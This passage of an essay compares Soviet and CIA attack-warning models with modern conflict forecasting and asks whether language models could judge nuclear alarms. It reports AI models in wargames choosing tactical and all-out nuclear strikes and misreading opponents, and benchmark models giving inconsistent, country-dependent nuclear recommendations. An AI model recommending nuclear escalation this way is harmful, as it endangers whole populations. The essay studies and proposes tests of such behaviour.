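The KGB's London office had to report on RYaN every two weeks, even when it had nothing new. According to the board, none of the political officers on the project there believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The office still sent whatever fitted the list, including a story about a local campaign for blood donors, which headquarters singled out as especially interesting. In March 1984 it sent Moscow a British newspaper's report about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance".

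These reports usually reached Moscow without context or a named source, so Moscow couldn't tell that a frightening cable had started as an ordinary news item. The reports seemed to confirm the leaders' fears, and headquarters then asked for more. Officers in London would have sent such reports whether or not an attack was coming, so their likelihood ratio was about 1, but Moscow seems to have treated them as evidence.

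The officers in London had months to think, but they were in some ways in a worse position than Petrov, who could report an alarm and say in the same call that he thought it was false. Much of this account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. East German files released since then support his general description of the project, but not every detail.

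### How far did leaders rely on the model?

The board believed that Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of an American attack, but said it wasn't clear how much VRYAN influenced them. It suspected that the program appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers and a computer's answer to a confusing question looked scientific. It found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the program's assessments.

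There is also some doubt about how well the computers worked. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, quotes Gordievsky as placing a large computer model of the correlation of forces in the Ministry of Defense, not the KGB. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, wrote in a document of the time that Soviet plans for computer applications risked never being carried out. The files that Schaefer and colleagues examined mention problems with software and algorithms that apparently nobody solved. These problems may have concerned indicator processing and not the older VRYAN model, but they are a reason not to assume that the whole system worked as intended.

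Soviet leaders' private remarks were less alarming than their speeches. In 1981 Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but wasn't willing to start one, and added that he might be wrong. At a Politburo meeting in May 1983, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko said he didn't think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, later dismissed RYaN as "window dressing".

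Historians also disagree about the most dangerous moment. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staffs practiced releasing nuclear weapons. The board concluded that some Soviet forces had prepared to preempt or counter a real attack launched under cover of the exercise. According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, the historian Simon Miles argues that the alert in East Germany and Poland began and ended before the exercise started. Neither account shows that a VRYAN score caused the alert.

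The model may have made already frightened Soviet leaders more afraid, but it's hard to say by how much, because they were also worried about the new American missiles and Ronald Reagan's speeches. The older leaders also remembered the German invasion of 1941.

### Was the computer to blame?

According to the board, even KGB officers with serious doubts about Andropov's views generally agreed that the United States might strike if it became much stronger than the Soviet Union. A committee with that belief would probably have thought the early 1980s dangerous even without a computer. The misleading cables from London would also have misled human readers.

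American analysts made a similar mistake without such a program. In May and August 1984 they said they strongly believed that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board called these estimates overconfident because the analysts knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions. It thought they should have set out several explanations and estimated the probability of each and the harm of wrongly rejecting it, which is close to the reasoning behind a decision threshold.

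The board gives another example of people acting well on little information. The officers running Able Archer saw signs that Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert and did nothing in response. The board says they were right but acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what such signs might mean.

Some of the faults were in the modeling itself. A single score, such as 45, hides the assumptions that produced it, and few Politburo members could have checked 40,000 elements. A threshold of 40 also makes a small change look very important. If the score had fallen from 41 to 39, the danger of an attack would hardly have changed, but the KGB would have told the leaders that the country was no longer secure.

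A formal model has the advantage that its assumptions are written down, so outsiders can test it if they have access. Running VRYAN on the data for 1950 would have shown it predicting a danger that never materialized. The KGB apparently didn't run this test, or didn't draw the obvious conclusion. Very few people outside the KGB could have run it, because the program was secret.

### The CIA's experiments with Bayes' rule

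The CIA sponsored its own experiments in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst, observed in an early article, *A Theorem for Prediction*, that evidence seldom settles a question and usually only makes one explanation somewhat more or less probable. His later article, *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described the trials.

In these trials, analysts set the starting odds of an event such as an imminent attack. They then supplied only a likelihood ratio for each new report, and a computer used it to update the running odds.

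The method spared analysts from having to keep defending their earlier conclusions, because nobody asked for their opinion on the main question again. It also spared them from combining dozens of reports in their heads, which some psychologists had found people do badly. Zlotnick wanted the method to complement ordinary analysis, especially for warning of attack, and never proposed that it replace the analysts.

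The trials revealed several difficulties:

- **Evidence goes out of date.** In the summer of 1962 Soviet leaders promised that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an honest promise would have lost value over time, because governments change their minds. A computer that stored its original effect on the odds would therefore become misleading unless somebody revised it.
- **Some evidence affects what the adversary does.** President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba. He was more likely to say this if he feared that missiles were coming, so a careless analyst might count the warning as evidence of missiles. But its purpose was to stop them from coming.
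- **Analysts doubt reports that don't fit their beliefs.** Cuban refugees described objects that looked like missiles. An analyst who thought Moscow would never do something so foolish would tend to disbelieve the refugees, and the reports would hardly change the odds.

Another difficulty is that the same evidence can become less informative during a crisis, when a warning matters most. Suppose an analyst is judging whether a large country is about to invade a small neighbor, is only applying pressure, or has normal relations with it. Troops would move to the border in 90% of invasions, 80% of pressure campaigns and 5% of normal periods. At first, the analyst thinks that if no invasion is coming, there is a 10% chance of a pressure campaign and a 90% chance of normal relations. Troop movements are then 7.2 times as likely with an invasion as without one. After weeks of threats, the analyst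 raises the chance of a pressure campaign, if no invasion is coming, to 95%. The same troop movements are now only about 1.2 times as likely with an invasion as without one, so they barely change the odds of an invasion.

The analyst is right to treat the troops as weak evidence by then, although they will look like an obvious clue after an invasion. Zlotnick points out that ordinary analysis has the same problems, and that Bayes' rule only helps people combine their judgments consistently. It can't correct a poor judgment about a particular report.

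Testing the method was also hard. Researchers could replay old crises, but they already knew how those had ended. They could follow current events, but dramatic events are rare, so they would need many trials to catch a few real surprises. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* compared the Bayesian method with conventional analysis on the question, from August 1969, of whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's new nuclear facilities within a month. The Soviet Union made no such attempt, and a single case like this can't distinguish a good method from one that always predicts peace.

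Later trials covered North Vietnam, the Sino-Soviet dispute and the Middle East. They combined Bayes' rule with a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts give separate estimates, see each other's answers and then revise their own. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes the Middle East study as the most complex of the three, with less satisfying results than the other two. The CIA's experiments were more careful than VRYAN, but they never showed that a computer could recognize a coming attack better than the analysts who supplied its numbers.

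### Forecasting wars from data

Political scientists have since tried to learn the warning signs of war from large numbers of past cases. In 2007 DARPA began funding the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, or ICEWS. Its software converts news reports into event data, which are records of who did what to whom and when. Statistical models then look for patterns that tend to come before rebellions, insurgencies and international crises. ViEWS, a project at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead.

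These forecasters have a major advantage over the KGB because they can test their models on conflicts that weren't used to build them. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model that distinguished countries heading for political instability from stable ones two years ahead with over 80% accuracy. It used only a few variables, which suggests that 40,000 elements are unnecessary.

A model that is 80% accurate will give mostly false alarms when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose 3 of 160 stable countries will fall into civil war next year, and a model classifies 80% of both groups correctly. It will catch two or three of the wars, but it will also flag about 31 countries that stay peaceful, so only about 7% of its warnings will be right. That may be good enough for an aid agency deciding where to send mediators, but not for a government deciding whether to put its bombers on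 alert.

Forecasts are also much more accurate for ongoing wars than for new ones. Suppose 30 of 200 countries are at war, and over the next year 27 of those wars continue, 3 end, and 2 new ones begin. A forecaster who predicts no change will be right about 195 countries, or 97.5%, and will correctly identify 27 of the 29 countries at war, but will miss both new wars. A high overall score can therefore hide complete failure at the task that matters for warning.

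In a 2022 article, Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting war in a country that has been at peace the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. Recent conflict is an excellent sign that more violence will follow, but it doesn't help in these cases. They found that the topics of newspaper articles provide some useful information. This supports the idea that a machine can learn from political context, since nobody had to specify in advance which news stories would matter.

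Nuclear attack is even harder to forecast. Most of the conflicts in these datasets are civil wars. The models learn from hundreds of them, but civil wars don't show how often a nuclear power would attack another one that could retaliate. A model could be very good at forecasting violence in the Sahel and still be unreliable at forecasting a nuclear attack between Russia and the United States.

### A monthly forecast and a ten-minute decision

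If a reliable forecast of nuclear attack existed, a warning system could use it as a prior. With the sensors from the earlier example and a forecast of a 0.1% chance of attack per month, a signal would mean about a 1% chance that an attack was under way. If the forecast rose to 1% per month, the same signal would mean about an 11% chance. The forecast would be useful even though the chance of an attack in any particular ten minutes remained tiny.

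A monthly forecast applies equally to every alarm in that month, so it can't distinguish an alarm showing five missiles from one showing five hundred. Petrov could take the number of missiles into account, but neither VRYAN nor a modern conflict model would have had that information.

People can also correct a bad forecast if they have months to do it. Soviet leaders could have asked their diplomats whether the Americans were preparing for war. They could also have noticed that the predicted attack had not come, and by late 1984 some of them seem to have done so. After a confirmed missile warning, however, they would have had at most about ten minutes to decide.

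An error in a slow forecast can still distort a decision made during those ten minutes. Suppose a Soviet leader had read in 1984 that the score, calculated from data on labor reserves and factory output, was down to 45, and concluded that an American attack was ten times as likely as usual. If a false alarm would otherwise have led him to put the chance of attack at 1%, he would then have put it at 9%.

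## Whether language models can supply and weigh the context

The KGB's VRYAN program could use only the 40,000 elements that people had chosen for it. A language model encodes broad knowledge of politics and history that nobody wrote down as rules. Its assessment of an alarm can include questions such as where the adversary's leader is, whether there is a crisis, and what anyone would gain by firing five missiles.

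To do what Slemon is said to have done at NORAD during the Thule alarm, a model would need three abilities. First, it would have to raise the question of where Khrushchev was when nothing on the display mentioned him, which is the relevance problem. Second, it would need a current and trustworthy answer, because last year's training data can't include a leader's current whereabouts and an adversary may have planted the report it finds. Third, it would have to adjust its estimate of the probability of an attack by the right amount. A model could easily have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might describe the premier's trip fluently but leave its estimate unchanged.

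### Reasoning about an opponent

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in a crisis. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models couldn't see these values.

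The models took into account what their opponents knew. The game occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the move was told it was an accident. After one accident, Claude reasoned that the opponent would think it was deliberate and might therefore see Claude's next escalation as part of a plan. An officer judging an alarm needs the same kind of reasoning to work out how his own side's alerts look to Moscow.

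The models forecast their opponents' moves only roughly. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. But Payne's scale puts large military exercises at 40 and a full-scale conventional assault at 80, so a forecast of exercises would count as accurate even if the opponent invaded, and a warning system has to tell these two apart.

The worst misjudgments came in games with a deadline. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. Gemini classed the threats as bluffs and predicted all-out conventional war at most, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. In another game, Gemini wrote that this habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic nuclear strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 resembled Axelrod's government that behaves predictably until the stakes are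 high enough, though Payne leaves open whether this pattern was deliberate.

GPT-5.2 made a different mistake about Claude, which often went further than it had said it would. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, but Payne thinks it was a deliberate strategy. As with the approaching aircraft, a wrong assumption about the other side's rationality led to a wrong conclusion about its intentions.

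One scenario fairly closely resembled a doubtful warning. In it, the models read that intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear strike, and that whoever hesitated would be destroyed. Claude cited its general briefing, which described intelligence about the opponent as moderate, "with significant gaps". It argued that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent, and did not escalate on its first turn. In a different game of the same scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn.

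Payne contrasts Claude's skepticism with Gemini's literal reading. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini had stronger evidence of a threat. Claude was on its first turn, whereas Gemini's opponent had already announced a final nuclear warning three times and had been escalating its actual use of nuclear weapons. It's also hard to know whether Claude's written doubts caused its restraint or only accompanied it. Payne made the models write their assessments before choosing, which helps, but acknowledges that this doesn't settle the question.

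### What the 95% counts

Summaries of Payne's paper often quote a figure of 95%, but they differ on whether it refers to nuclear threats or nuclear use. The paper gives the same figure for both. In 95% of games (20 of 21), both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, which could mean as little as announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in the same share of games.

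Neither figure refers to all-out nuclear war, which a model reached only three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but the main text says that in both cases it had chosen something less extreme and the game's accident rule did the rest. (Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself.)

The rules also encouraged escalation. A side gained territory by choosing a more forceful action than its opponent, and won the game by gaining enough of it. Deaths didn't count in the score. Several scenarios included warnings to the models that backing down would be a disaster. The 95% is therefore a poor guide to how often these models would recommend using nuclear weapons in a real crisis. It is even less informative about false alarms, because each side always received accurate information about what the other had just done.

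### Different answers to the same question

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, which Jensen and colleagues published in August 2026, is much larger and has simpler questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to each of eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

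In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. A model's five answers to a prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

This inconsistency is less serious than it sounds. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44% of the time. The researchers had also left some randomness in the models' answers and shuffled the order of the options. A warning system could put the same question to a model a hundred times and average the answers. That would remove most of the random variation, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Gemini was the most consistent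 model, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

All eight models, including GPT-5.2, recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of escalation answers. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 used at least a tactical nuclear weapon in 64% of its games. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon during a game but only one when answering a prompt. But the large difference suggests that the results depend heavily on the setup, and that neither study found a fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons that a designer could rely on.

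### Sound judgment or prejudice?

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in an average of 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States.

This may be sound judgment, because Pakistan's policy is to threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. An adviser who gave Pakistan and the United States the same advice would be ignoring that policy. When advising China, the models mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first in a quarter of the answers the researchers reviewed by hand.

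It may also be prejudice. A model trained on thousands of articles calling North Korea reckless might recommend reckless options to North Korea whatever its situation. The study's design doesn't let us tell the two explanations apart, because it has no correct answers or human experts' answers to compare with the models'. Jensen and colleagues say that calling a difference a bias would require a neutral reference point. The models also differed from one another, with seven of the eight recommending nuclear options most often for North Korea and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommending them more often for France and Pakistan.

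The benchmark varied which country received the advice, but a warning system would have to assess the adversary. Still, a model that associates North Korea with nuclear threats would probably also rate an alarm about North Korean missiles as more credible. That would be a good prior if the association were accurate, but if it came from the tone of newspaper articles, the model would be more likely to treat a false alarm as real.

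The added sentences raise a similar difficulty. They said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. They increased the share of nuclear recommendations for three of the models, by up to 8 percentage points. Higher stakes can be a good reason to act at a lower probability of attack, but they aren't a reason to think an attack is more likely. The benchmark records what the models recommend, not the probability they assign to an attack, so it can't show whether the sentences changed that probability or the level at which the models would act.

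The remaining models in the benchmark were ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Neither study covers newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better or worse.

### How well AI systems forecast

Forecasting tests do require probabilities, and they have the advantage that the answers eventually become known. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

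ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a gap of 0.017. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, used several models to search for information, make forecasts and combine the forecasts.

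The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares the models with people whose predictions were last collected two years ago. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm and has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable with time and plans to collect new human predictions this autumn.

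Another objection is that on questions taken from prediction markets, the systems receive the current market price and can do well by copying it. A missile warning would come with no market price to copy. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculated that no entrant had clearly beaten the price it was given, after allowing for the number of entrants, and that the superforecasters hadn't either.

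Results from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, show the same trend, but later. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the platform's professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, by 9 to 20 points on the platform's own scale. The smallest margin could have been due to chance. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals won again in a tournament from January to April 2026. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open competition, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

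The best AI forecasters are now probably about as good as very good human ones on ordinary questions. Their skill at geopolitics is less clear, because the published overall scores combine it with other subjects. ForecastBench uses records of armed conflict but also share prices and Wikipedia pages, and Metaculus (2026) lists geopolitics alongside science, technology, health and AI.

### From forecasting to missile warning

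Much of this success depends on having current facts. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing a system's ability to search made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. Searching also takes time. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies says a model can do a week's research in half an hour. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about that long to arrive, so the system would have to do most of its research before any alarm and keep the results up to date.

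The bots also make factual mistakes that no competent officer would make. Some have treated an open question as already settled and submitted a near-certain forecast. A warning system that made this kind of error might mistake an article about a planned exercise, or a novel about a war, for news.

A system could win forecasting tournaments and still misjudge the chance of a nuclear attack by a factor of 100, because errors about rare events barely change a Brier score. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 1% a year and a forecaster says 0.01%. This error worsens the forecaster's Brier score by about 0.0001 on average, which is 1/200 of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. Yet in the worked example of a crisis alarm, the same difference changed the probability of an attack from 50% to 1%.

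Changing an estimate by the right amount is most like answering what forecasters call a conditional question, such as "If their leader were in New York, how would that change the chance of an attack?" An ordinary question would be "Will there be an attack this month?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts its author spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best people. This is a second-hand account of tests on older models, but it concerns the ability that matters most here.

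There are other signs that language models are weak forecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from a prediction market, and mostly did worse than forecasts based only on how often such events happen. Among the more successful bots in a Metaculus tournament in late 2025, those built to calculate these base rates carefully tended to score higher. In two small experiments, prompts with "Bayesian" in their title did worse than others, which suggests that telling a model to use Bayes' rule isn't enough to make it use the rule well.

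### Would a model doubt a sensor?

None of these studies tests whether a language model would doubt a sensor for the right reasons. Payne's models received accurate reports of each other's moves, the benchmark tested models on courses of action, and the forecasting questions had no sensors in them. Tao's small trial with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used warning data, but it varied an adviser's reliability, not the political situation. If anyone has published such a test with a recent model, it isn't well known.

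It wouldn't be hard to build a test that gives a model the same sensor report several times and changes only the context. For example, a satellite detects five missiles rising from one base in an invented country. The table shows some possible changes to the context and their reasonable effects.

| What changes | Effect on the chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| The country's president is visiting the target's capital | Much lower |
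| The president is on holiday at home | About the same |
| An ultimatum expired an hour ago | Higher |
| The country owns six missiles, not a thousand | Higher, because five is now nearly everything it has |

The last row tests whether a model is just repeating the story of Petrov, the Soviet officer who rightly disbelieved a warning of five missiles. Any model trained on the internet will have that story in its training data, and could apply his reasoning to a country that has only six missiles without weighing the difference. For the same reason, the test should use invented countries, sensors and leaders, and vary the number of missiles.

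The model should give a probability each time, and the testers should measure how much the odds change. Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance of an attack when the president is at home. If its estimate falls to 1.2% when the president is in the target's capital, the odds have fallen by a factor of about 20. An estimate of 19% would mean the visit had almost no effect, and an estimate of 0.01% would mean the odds had fallen by a factor of about 2,500. The testers can make this comparison without knowing the true chance of an attack.

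The testers do need some idea of how large the change should be. Before the test, a group of specialists could independently estimate how much the visit should matter. Their estimates might range from 5 to 40 times. A model would pass if its answer fell within that range. If the specialists' estimates ranged from 2 to 10,000 times, the testers should drop the case, because there would be no agreed answer to compare with.

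The same method would help test for prejudice. The testers could describe a country's nuclear policy, record and situation in full, then present the country once as North Korea and once under an invented name. If the model rated the alarm more credible for North Korea, it would be using something beyond the facts in the briefing. That might be real knowledge the testers had left out, so they would need to ask the model for its reasons and check them.

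Each case could come in several versions to test the three abilities separately. In the easiest, the first line of the briefing states the relevant fact, so the model only has to weigh it. In a harder version, the fact is in one sentence of a hundred pages of news, some of it out of date. In the hardest, the fact is missing, and the model may ask three questions before it answers. A model that does well on the first version and badly on the last can weigh context but can't be trusted to look for it.

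Some of the cases must involve real attacks, because otherwise a model that called every alarm false would get a perfect score. The writers could first decide whether an attack or a fault caused the report, and then write a history consistent with that cause. The cases could include surprise attacks in calm periods and attacks disguised as exercises. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of such attacks, the testers would need to run it on about 300 of them without a miss. They should also run each case many times, because models often changed their answers in the benchmark. Serving officers should be given the same cases, since nobody knows how well they would do either.

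Passing the test would show only that a model's answers match specialists' judgments about invented attacks, and the specialists have never seen a real nuclear attack. Failing would be more informative, because a model that overlooked a visiting president in a written test would probably do the same during an alarm. The testers would have to keep most of the cases secret, or later models would learn the answers from the internet, as current models have learned about Petrov.
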